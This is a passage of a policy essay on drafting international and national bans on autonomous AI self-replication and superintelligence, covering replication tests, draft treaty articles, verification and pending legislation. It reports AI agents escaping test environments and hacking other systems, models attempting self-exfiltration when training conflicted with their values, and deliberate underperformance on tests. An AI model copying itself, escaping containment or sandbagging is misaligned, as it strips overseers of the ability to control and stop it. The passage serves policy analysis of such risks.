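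It is more useful to ask who could turn the copy off. A copy that relies on a hosted model stops working when the company closes its account, provided the company can recognise it. A copy with its own weights on a captured computer doesn't depend on a company, so people have to find every machine it has reached. By this standard, the Qwen agents that Claude launched are the more serious case, even though they share none of Claude's weights. An agent of the first kind could also become the second by moving its instructions and memory to an open-weight model when a company cuts it off.

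For open-weight models, the first of AISI's four parts is barely an obstacle, because anyone can download the weights. For closed models it remains the main obstacle, and its difficulty depends on the developer's security as well as the model's skill. Whether a given model can replicate could therefore depend on which company holds it.

### Ability and inclination

In all the tests described so far, the agent was told what to do. Palisade Research explicitly prompted its agents to replicate, and its experiment was meant to measure their ability to do so, not their inclination. AISI has been less consistent, defining self-replication in its *Trends Report* as models making copies "without being explicitly prompted to do so" but taking its success rates from tests in which the model was told what to do. AISI found no evidence that models had tried to replicate spontaneously.

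*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an attempt to test directly whether an agent is inclined to replicate. The agent had to maintain an online service running on a group of computers, and its instructions did not mention replication. The researchers created conditions such as sustained heavy demand or a shortage of resources and watched whether the agent decided to copy itself.

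This is a sensible design, but its results would be hard to interpret. Running more copies of a program is the normal response to heavy demand, so an agent that copied itself for this reason might be doing its job well. To be informative about safety, the test would have to show whether the agent would also copy itself when its operators would object, and it would have to make their objection clear.

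Other experiments give some reason for concern because models in them tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control, for example when training conflicted with values they already had. AISI cited this research when it introduced RepliBench, and suggested that lack of ability, more than lack of motive, might have kept models from doing this outside the laboratory. But the researchers had set up the conflict, so their results do not show how often such a motive would arise in ordinary use.

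Agents have also exceeded their instructions without replicating. OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026 in which its AI agents got out of a test environment and hacked other systems. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test from the same month in which the institute ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with open internet access and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it. These agents pursued their assigned goals by means their testers had not approved, so an agent could conceivably copy itself to achieve a goal, without any wish to survive.

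An agent with no inclination of its own to spread could still do so if a person told it to. Criminals could give an open-weight model that instruction, as Palisade Research did, and AISI notes that simple techniques can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals. A model's good behaviour therefore gives some protection against accidents but very little against misuse. It protects better against misuse when the weights are closed, because the developer can monitor what people ask the model to do.

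### Surviving against defenders

Security specialists have been less alarmed by these results than the researchers. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade Research's director, said that the world was fast approaching the point where nobody would be able to shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He says in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a Swiss business school, called the result "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

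That description is fair, but worms can do a lot of damage without a planner. Unlike an ordinary worm, which can do only what its author foresaw, a planner can work out how to use an unfamiliar machine. O'Reilly's objection is stronger, because the tests measured how often an agent could make a copy, but not how long a copy lasted while someone was trying to remove it.

In *SOCK*, Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues (2025) build this second question into their definition. In their benchmark, a model must produce a running copy, and the replication must persist and work in different computing environments. They grade replication and persistence on separate scales, which is a good idea because a copy that administrators delete within an hour is a much smaller problem than one that stays for a year. They believed theirs were the first formal definitions, although the Fudan team and AISI had both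 published definitions months before.

A replicator spreads only if it copies itself faster than defenders remove the copies. Zhou and Freeman think that one living on household devices might take days to double in number. If it doubled every three days without interference, defenders would have to remove a little over a fifth of the copies each day to make it shrink. Removing fewer would only slow its growth. An agent that usually succeeds in laboratory tests could therefore die out on a well-run network, and a less capable one could still spread if nobody checks the machines it runs on.

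The choice of target therefore matters. O'Reilly was talking about companies, which have staff to watch their networks. Hardly anyone watches a TV box, and its owner may notice only that it has become slow. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic recommends making systems harder to break into and preparing for a world in which replicators "are here to stay".

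## Drafting a ban on autonomous replication

In March 2024, senior scientists from China, the United States and other countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on red lines. Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists replication first: "No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself" unless a person explicitly approves and assists. The rule also covers creating new systems of "similar or greater abilities".

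The words "be able to" make this a capability test. They may have been deliberate, since the next red line, on seeking power, concerns only the actions a system takes. Withholding approval does not change whether a model can copy itself, so the rule, read literally, covers any system that could make a copy if it got loose, even if its operators would never allow it to. The rule excludes only systems that cannot copy themselves without a person's help, for example because someone else holds the key to their weights.

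The phrase about similar abilities stops an agent from evading the rule by giving its copy slightly different weights. It may not cover a copy much weaker than the original, such as the Qwen agents that Claude launched in Palisade Research's tests.

The scientists wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, they also wanted developers to make this case to their own governments. This is hard to prove for replication, because a model that fails to replicate in a test may still be able to do so by a route the testers didn't think of.

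### The Global Call

In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. More than 300 prominent people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, have signed it, asking governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026.

One of the organisers' examples is a ban on the "development and deployment of AI systems capable of replicating" themselves without "explicit human authorization". This goes further than the laser protocol in two ways, because it is another capability test and it also bans development. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes an earlier version that covered only deployment, so a laboratory could have built such a system as long as it did not put it into service.

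The word "authorization" leaves a gap, because a criminal who tells an open-weight model to spread across strangers' computers has given explicit human authorization. A treaty would have to specify whose permission counts.

The organisers treat their wording as an example. They endorse no specific red line and expect scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. They held six workshops in five countries in the six months after the launch, and report that the same six risks, including loss of control, came up every time. So far, participants have agreed on subjects but not on rules. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) covers one of these meetings, which 76 experts from 16 countries attended. It lists loss of control among its subjects, with a warning that its specific red lines "do not represent full consensus".

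Some proposals restrict what a system does rather than what it can do. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a boundary that AI systems must not cross. An explainer on the AI website of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls such rules red lines for AI behaviours and recommends that developers build the limits into their systems. A model that could copy itself but reliably refused to would comply. Developers could accept this kind of rule much more easily, but it depends on training that anyone can cheaply undo in an open-weight model.

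### Laws and company thresholds

Legislators have mostly avoided capability tests. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, collected 127 prohibitions from laws, bills and official guidance in places without a frontier developer, such as Brazil, Japan and the EU. Of these, 90 prohibit a use of AI, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. None sets a threshold at which a capability becomes illegal.

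The closest thing to a rule on replication is in New South Wales, Australia, where the state's AI assessment framework includes "self-replication limits" and real-time kill switches. State agencies must use the framework, but it does not bind the companies that build the models. The limits restrict how an agency operates a system, so they are closer to a use ban than to either of the other tests.

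In the United States, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, as described by Rep. Sherman's office, would fund research into ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication, self-awareness and ambition, and to prevent all three. The bill would not prohibit self-replication or anything else.

Chinese regulators have described the danger more fully than they have regulated it. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework of September 2024 did not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, replicate itself and seek power. A revision a year later added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report on AI agents, published by a standards body in spring 2026, that mapped 11 threats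 and proposed eight new standards. Three government departments then issued guidelines on agents on 8 May, the first time China had treated agents as a separate subject, according to Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. These rules concern the supervision of agents in use, so an agent that copied itself against its user's wishes would presumably break them, as would an agent that made an ordinary mistake such as buying the wrong train ticket.

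Companies rely much more on capability tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds that the thresholds in companies' safety frameworks are largely qualitative or based on capability, and lack the numbers needed to enforce them consistently.

A threshold for replication could lead to the kind of dispute that arose in July 2026, when OpenAI models seemed to cross a threshold for hacking. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" if a model reached its "critical" level, defined partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help. In the test escape OpenAI disclosed that month, two of its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face. In a Fortune article (Nolan, 2026), two campaigners say the models appeared to meet the definition. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether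 they did, and promised a technical report.

One of the two, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, also pointed out a possible defence. The definition referred to flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were severe enough. By then OpenAI had already released one of the models. OpenAI had to interpret a threshold that would have required it to stop work, so a treaty would at least need somebody else to decide whether the threshold had been met.

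### An illustrative draft

The draft below is only an illustration. It follows the structure of the laser protocol, with a prohibited object, a ban on transfers, a duty of precaution, an exemption for incidental cases and a definition that includes a number. Article 1 has three alternative versions.

> Article 1 (use ban). No party may use an AI system for autonomous replication, or supply one to anyone it knows intends to do so.
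>
> Article 1 (design test). No party may develop, use or transfer an AI system specifically designed for autonomous replication, whether as its sole function or as one of its functions.
>
> Article 1 (capability test). No party may develop, use or transfer an AI system capable of autonomous replication.
>
> Article 2. Parties must take all feasible precautions against autonomous replication, including testing models before release, protecting weights and keeping a way to stop every copy.
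>
> Article 3. Parties may allow replication that is incidental to running a computer service or a contained test, if the owner of every computer involved has agreed and a named person can stop every copy.
>
> Article 4. Autonomous replication means that an AI system, without human help, starts a working copy of itself on another computer, and the copy either runs for 24 hours or starts a further copy. A copy is any system that can carry on the original's work, whatever weights it uses.

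Each party would also have to apply Article 1 to companies and individuals in its territory, since they build and run most AI systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, has such a clause.

The transfer clause matters more for AI models than it did for lasers. A company that publishes a model's weights transfers the model to everybody, including people in states that have not joined, and cannot take it back. Publishing a capable model would therefore be illegal under the capability test. Under the use ban, it would be illegal only if the publisher knew that a particular recipient meant to misuse the model, and a company posting a file on the internet hardly ever knows that.

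The 24-hour figure in Article 4 is arbitrary, but it excludes copies that crash or that an administrator promptly deletes. The alternative condition, about a further copy, keeps a worm from staying legal by moving to a new machine every 23 hours. Like the eyesight figure in the laser protocol, the 24-hour figure describes a result, so it would not help an engineer decide whether a model was allowed.

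For that, the capability test needs a threshold, which could be based on the length of task a model can complete. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that autonomous replication would require the ability to do software tasks lasting weeks. In August 2025, GPT-5 could do about half of the tasks that take a person 2 hours and 17 minutes. But the much weaker models in the Fudan experiments had already made working copies of themselves on hardware they were given, so a threshold of weeks would have exempted all of them. METR was estimating what a model would need to survive in the real world, a more demanding standard than Article 4 sets.

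The parties could instead choose a success rate, such as 5 per cent of attempts in an agreed test. A model with exactly that success rate would still have about a 60 per cent chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so testers would need many more attempts. Even with 100 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 4 per cent would reach the limit in more than a third of tests. The rate also depends on which tools the testers give the model and how well they defend the target machines. A developer and an inspector could therefore both test the same model honestly and disagree about whether it was legal.

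### Five cases

The table applies each version of Article 1, together with the other articles, to five cases.

| Case | Use ban | Design test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts extra copies of an agent on its owner's instruction | Permitted | Permitted | Bans the agent if it could have made the copies by itself |
| A safety laboratory runs a contained test | Permitted | Permits testing a general model, but bans building a replicator to study | Bans the model if it passes |
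| A general model that nobody trained to replicate passes the tests | Permitted until somebody uses it to replicate | Missed | Banned |
| Any user can tell an open-weight model to copy itself | Catches a user who spreads it without permission, but not the publisher | Missed, unless somebody adapts it for the purpose | Banned, and so is publishing it |
| An agent copies only its instructions | Caught if somebody sends it to spread, missed if it starts by itself | Caught if its instructions tell it to spread | Bans almost any agent that can operate a computer |

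In the cloud service case, a person asks for the copies, but many real services add copies automatically when demand rises, and nobody approves each one. Article 3 allows this under the use ban as long as the owner of the machines has agreed and someone can stop the copies. But Article 3 permits only acts of copying, and the capability test bans the system itself, so a company could break the rule by having an agent with that capability, even if it used the agent in an orderly way.

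The capability test creates a similar problem for the laboratory. A researcher who tests a general model for replication learns that the model is illegal only after it passes, when the laboratory already has it. The drafters could exempt any system that stays in a sealed environment. But a frontier developer could describe its own data centre that way, and the exemption would then cover most of the development that the capability test was meant to prevent. The design test would allow the laboratory to examine a general model but not to build something like the Toronto researchers' prototype worm, which they made to study the danger.

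With open-weight models, whether someone breaks the use ban depends on what the user does. If the drafters extend Article 3 beyond services and tests to cover private use, a user who tells a model to copy itself between his own computers breaks no rule, provided he can stop it. If he sends it to other people's machines, he, not the publisher, breaks the ban.

A design test suits only the agent that copies just its instructions. These are usually written in ordinary language, so an investigator can read them to check for an instruction to spread. If "copy" meant a copy of the weights, none of the three versions would cover this agent. But the last sentence of Article 4 counts any system that can carry on the original's work, so the capability test covers every agent that can copy a text file to another computer and start a program there, including most agents that people use to write software.

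### Abilities that nobody designed

Above all, a ban on replication needs to deal with a general model that can replicate even though nobody intended it to. The design test misses such a model, because its developer could truthfully tell an inspector that replication was not one of the model's functions.

The design test would still catch some people. A developer who rewarded a model for spreading to new machines would leave evidence in the training records, and a criminal's program for turning an open-weight model into a worm would itself be evidence. But criminals are unlikely to obey a treaty or keep files for inspectors, and the models they would use are legal under this version of the ban.

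The capability test covers the general model and many models already in use, such as the Claude and GPT models that Palisade Research tested. People have downloaded open-weight models with similar abilities, and no government could recall every copy.

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models had been less useful, The Straits Times reports. GLM-5.2 is the only open-weight model that completed the whole copying cycle in Zhou and Freeman's experiment. Depending on how the parties set the test, a ban on models that can copy themselves could have denied Hugging Face the tool it used to investigate the kind of emergency the ban would be meant to prevent.

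An easy test would ban useful products, so negotiators could set a harder one that bans only models able to keep copies running for a week on a network whose staff are trying to remove them. Most or all current models might be legal under this test, which would make the treaty much easier to accept. But the ban would apply to a model only once it could already defeat competent defenders, and its developer would discover this after training it, so the test would give very little warning.

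### Banning the act instead

A supporter of a ban could answer that Article 1 can forbid anyone to cause or permit an AI system to replicate without approval, and need not describe a kind of AI system. The system's purpose and other capabilities would then be irrelevant, just as a law against letting a dog roam does not have to list dangerous breeds.

This is the strongest answer to the problem and gives sensible results in all five cases. The cloud service and the laboratory have approval. The company with a capable general model complies as long as it keeps the model under control. A user who sends an open-weight model or an agent's instructions to strangers' computers has caused unapproved replication. An operator who carelessly lets such an agent spread by itself has permitted unapproved replication. The use ban would miss that operator, because he did not use the agent for replication.

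The owner of the computer that receives the copy would have to approve it, and so would a named person who answers for the copy and can stop it. If the rule did not require the owner's consent, a criminal could approve his own attack. The rule also needs the named person because an agent might rent a server as an ordinary customer, with money it had earned or stolen, and the cloud company would not know that nobody was in charge.

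*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a similar rule for military AI. A mission plan would have to authorise in advance the kinds of copy a system could make and the number of generations. Each copy would have its own entry in a register, under the system that made it, and a commander would answer for it. An order to withdraw permission would go to every copy and, on devices with the right hardware, would physically stop it. This could work for an army that owns all the machines involved, but a copy that had escaped to somebody's TV box would not be in the register, and the box would not have the hardware to stop it.

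A more basic weakness of banning the act is that nobody breaks the rule until replication has happened. Schwab and colleagues point out that authorities can test for a capability before release, but can enforce a rule on uses only after someone has broken it. That is good enough for many offences, but a successful replicator could keep spreading after the police had arrested the person who released it, and punishing that person would not remove the copies.

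The word "permit" also brings the capability test back. Suppose a company's agent copies itself to another firm's servers through a flaw nobody knew about. To decide whether the company permitted this, a court would ask whether it should have known the agent could do it and whether its security was adequate. Both questions depend on test results. Mistaken results would do less damage here than in Article 1, though. If a test wrongly found that a model could copy itself, its developer would take some unnecessary precautions, whereas under a capability ban it would lose the model. Parties could also tie the precautions in Article 2 to the results by requiring stricter security for the weights of any model that copied itself in more than a certain share of attempts.

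Publishers of open-weight models remain a problem under this wording too. If publishing a capable model counts as permitting whatever its users later do with it, the rule amounts to a ban on publishing capable models. If it does not, the easiest way to get a replicator remains available. The negotiators would have to choose between these outcomes, whatever wording they used.

The reply therefore avoids defining a dangerous model, but it gives up much of what made the laser ban preventive. The laser protocol bars armies from using or selling a certain kind of weapon at all, whereas a ban on unapproved replication would let developers make, use and sell models as capable as they liked, so long as the models didn't copy themselves without approval. Part of the rule would also duplicate existing law, since breaking into other people's computers is already a crime in most countries. The ban would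 add a duty on operators who let replication happen, a rule for agents on rented machines, and an obligation on governments to enforce both.

### What an inspector could see

Under a use ban, inspectors would have nothing to look for until a copy turned up somewhere it should not be. They could then examine the captured machine, its network records and the model's instructions, and try to trace who had started the replication. Police already investigate computer crime this way, but tracing would be harder here because the copy may be several generations away from any human decision.

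Applying the design test would mean examining the developer's files to see what the company had rewarded the model for in training, which tools it had built and what its staff had written about them. Companies guard this material closely. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for many kinds of agreement. These seem especially suitable here, because an engineer is likely to know a project's purpose even if nobody wrote it down.

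To test a model's capabilities, an inspector would need to run it. Anyone can run an open-weight model without permission. With a closed model, the developer might worry that inspectors would steal the weights, and the inspectors might worry that the developer had given them a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the evaluation in a protected part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, and checking that the weights match those the company uses. They warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government and that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. Even perfectly secure hardware would not show whether a model had deliberately underperformed on the test.

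A ban on unapproved replication would ideally let the inspector compare a list of approved copies with the copies actually running. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. They think it more promising to prevent the weights from leaving a data centre and then to watch that data centre closely. One measure they discuss for another purpose, a limit on how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, would help keep the weights inside. At an outgoing limit of one megabyte a second, a 244-gigabyte model would take nearly three days to copy out, while the same connection could carry more than 100,000 words of text a second to users. An inspector could check such a limit without reading the company's code.

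All of this applies only to closed models in known data centres, not to models already on people's own computers. It also would not stop an agent from sending out its instructions, which are small enough to pass through any limit that still allowed text. In those cases the parties would depend on someone noticing and reporting the copies. But of the 127 existing prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected, 56 per cent do not specify who would detect a violation, and most of the others leave the regulated party to monitor itself.

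### What states would give up

The capability test would require governments to give up the most. The United States would have to restrict some of its companies' best-selling products, and China would lose many of the open-weight models that its developers promote abroad partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify them. Neither government has shown any sign of wanting that. The design test would require governments to give up almost nothing and would change very little, because hardly any respectable company sets out to build a replicator.

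A ban on unapproved replication looks easier to accept. Few governments would want AI systems spreading with nobody in charge, and Chinese leaders have said so publicly. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute, quotes Xi Jinping calling in July 2026 for laws and emergency systems to ensure that AI is "always under human control". It also notes that a Chinese standards body's framework of September 2026 covers reports of AI systems resisting shutdown and breaking containment. MIRI compiled the memo to show that China is willing to cooperate, and such general statements do not commit a government to any particular text. Still, they suggest that a rule against uncontrolled copying would not meet open opposition at the start, as the laser ban did from the US government in January 1995.

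Armed forces may, however, find controlled replication useful. The authorised copying in *Law at the Speed of AI* would continue when communications are cut off, which is also when autonomous weapons are most valuable. An army that copied software only between its own machines would satisfy the rule as long as somebody could still stop the copies when the radio link was down, since the army owns the computers and a commander answers for the copies. The rule would restrict intelligence agencies much more. An AI agent that could find its own way through an enemy's network, copying itself from machine to machine, would be a powerful tool for spying or sabotage, but it would break the rule because the enemy would never agree to the copies. Agencies that wanted such a tool would press for their own approval to count in place of the owner's, an exception that would leave the best-equipped builders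 of replicators free to continue.

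## Bans on self-improving AI and superintelligence

Some people have gone further and drafted bans on superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published a model treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill has the same aim. The drafters have to describe something that nobody has seen. Both the treaty and the American bill would also ban things that companies already do.

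### A treaty that cites the laser protocol

Most of the model treaty's precedents come from nuclear arms control. But the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty limits the spread of a weapon that some states already had, while Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from ever building superintelligence. They cite the laser protocol as a precedent for this kind of ban and reprint its first article.

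The laser ban is a precedent for acting early, but not for controlling what happens in laboratories. The paper calls the protocol a precedent for preventing the *development* of a dangerous technology, but the protocol leaves development legal. The paper acknowledges that the protocol's wording doesn't try to stop anyone from testing a blinding laser or making one by accident. The treaty it proposes has to prevent both for superintelligence, because it argues that a single superintelligence made anywhere could kill everyone.

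The treaty defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not test for this capability, because only the destruction of humanity would conclusively show that a system had it. A system that failed such a test might also pass after only a few more months of training. Article I therefore also forbids activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence, and later articles specify them.

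Another clause requires the parties to assume that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without authorisation is aiming for superintelligence. Under the laser protocol, an investigator has to find out what a weapon's designers meant it to do, whereas under this clause the size of the project is enough to establish intent, so nobody has to search the company's files. The disadvantage is that a company that trained an oversized model only to translate novels would also count as trying to build superintelligence.

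### Training compute in place of capability

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training according to what the finished model could do, but nobody can confidently predict this beforehand. They instead base the limit on training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance and an inspector can estimate from the number of chips and how long they ran.

The treaty bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. For models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, it bans further training above 10^23 FLOP. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s has to be in a monitored site. (The H100 is an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.)

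The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to break. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take two years to reach 10^24. At half speed, which is more realistic, the larger run would take four years. The owner of an unmonitored set of chips could therefore do small projects but would need years to finish a forbidden one.

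An engineer can tell in advance whether a project is legal under a compute limit, which is not possible with the eyesight figure in the laser protocol. However, a compute limit can become outdated, as the 400-gramme limit on exploding bullets did. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer would not have to tell anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also expects AI to keep improving under a compute limit, through better data and algorithms.

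The treaty's technical body can propose lowering the treaty's limits, and in urgent cases its director can lower them for 30 days, though the United States and China can each veto these changes. The treaty also restricts research that advances toward superintelligence or would make violations harder to detect. In any training run above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only methods on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must check the code and approve the run in writing.

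Chips would be easier to control than research. Frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Governments would have 120 days to list their large chip clusters and move them into declared sites. They would rely on intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research rules. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, so the research rules would be much easier to break unnoticed than the chip rules.

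Another weakness is that the treaty limits further training of existing models but lets people keep running them. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues warn that limiting training would not be enough once a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people run models, which would be more intrusive.

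### What the treaty shares with the laser ban

Like the laser protocol, the treaty would ban something before anyone had it and protect useful technology that resembles it. People could keep using current AI, and the technical body could exempt work on self-driving vehicles or medicine.

The main difference is how much governments and companies would give up. Under the laser ban, the Pentagon gave up one rifle-mounted weapon, and Norinco apparently lost one product. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would cap training compute below the level used for models that companies had already released in 2025, so it would end frontier training everywhere. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will to do this. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice, and they think the real risk is higher, but a government that puts the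 risk much lower has little reason to sign.

The treaty is also meant to end eventually, for example once researchers have a record of many years of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The laser protocol has no such condition, since its parties did not expect to need blinding lasers later. Finke found no specific conditions for ending the whole agreement in any of the arms-control and environmental treaties he examined, including those on nuclear and biological weapons. Any such condition for AI could be manipulated, because companies that wanted to resume training would work hard to meet it on paper. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions.

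### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. OpenAI released its Astra model the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). That term usually means AI that equals human reasoning, so if Astra did qualify, the summary's definition already covered a product on sale.

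The sponsors had narrowed the definition by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the definition now covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or that can plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Applying "most" requires a list of domains or tasks, and the result depends on what the list includes. A language model might easily outperform humans in most school subjects but not in most jobs.

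The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, ten times the model treaty's limit. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

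| | Laser protocol | Model treaty | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Lasers designed to blind | AI able to destroy humanity | AI better than people at most tasks, or able to destroy or disempower humanity |
| How to identify it | By its designers' purpose | By capability, with training compute as a substitute | By capability, including a list of warning signs |
| Forbidden acts | Use and transfer | Development and deployment, large training runs, some research | Development, possession, funding and deployment |
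| Checks | None | Inspectors, chip registers, interviews, intelligence | A new federal department |

The sponsors argue mainly from recent incidents. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all admitted that their AI escaped control and hacked into other companies' systems. At OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice. It also notes that all three companies had promised to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards. These promises are a strong argument for a pause, because the law would hold the companies to something they had already offered to do, but a weaker one for a permanent ban, which none of them had promised.

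In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) reports that some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology chief executives were urging the UN to act at the same time. President Trump told the General Assembly that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". By contrast, President Clinton told the Senate in 1997 that American forces did not need blinding lasers.

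### Warning signs that AI already shows

The bill's broadest prohibition covers "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six it lists include a system's ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify its own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of these traits.

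In Reason, a libertarian magazine, Del Schlangen objects that AI already in use has the capabilities the bill would ban. In a September press release, the bill's sponsors said today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". By their account, the bill would outlaw AI that frontier laboratories have today. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, not only intentional ones.

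Schlangen's reading seems right, and some of the traits apply even more widely than he suggests. A program that bluffs at poker, for example, deceives people. Anyone who had downloaded a capable open-weight model would possess a banned system. The phrase "could lead to" broadens the ban further, as if the delegates in Vienna had banned rangefinders because they could lead to blinding lasers.

The sponsors could answer that they mean to outlaw current systems because they consider them already out of control. That policy would be coherent, but it would give up the main advantage of a preventive ban, that nobody yet depends on what it forbids. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. He evidently wants to keep much of the technology, but the list of traits makes that difficult.

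### Where assistance ends

In November 2026 Casar called for a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this might win Republican support. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and does not define it.

Recursive self-improvement should be easier to define than superintelligence, because people can observe it happening in a laboratory. But a version of it is already under way. AI writes most of the leading laboratories' code. According to Schlangen, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A ban on using AI to make better AI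 would therefore forbid these companies' normal way of working.

The share of code that AI writes would be a poor threshold for a ban, because it does not show who chose what to build. Suppose a laboratory spends half its time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a project that took 100 days will take 55, even though people still make every decision about the research.

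The same example counts against a limit on speed. A regulator might decide that a near-doubling "greatly accelerates" research, in the bill's words, even though no AI is directing the work. Progress can also speed up because a company has bought more chips. And the regulator could measure the acceleration only after it happened.

A better line would depend on who makes the decisions. Research on a new model involves choosing what to try, testing it on a small scale, deciding which changes to keep, and training the next model with them. An AI is assisting if it writes the test code, or if it suggests fifty changes and a researcher picks three after studying the results. If the AI picks the three itself and starts training its successor, it is directing the research. A law could draw this line by forbidding any large training run unless a named person has chosen the changes and approved the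 run.

Such a rule would have the same weakness as a requirement for human control over weapons. A researcher who approves fifty changes in an afternoon because the AI has usually been right technically complies with the law, but the AI is directing the work. Lawmakers could require the researcher to explain each change, but an AI could write the explanations too.

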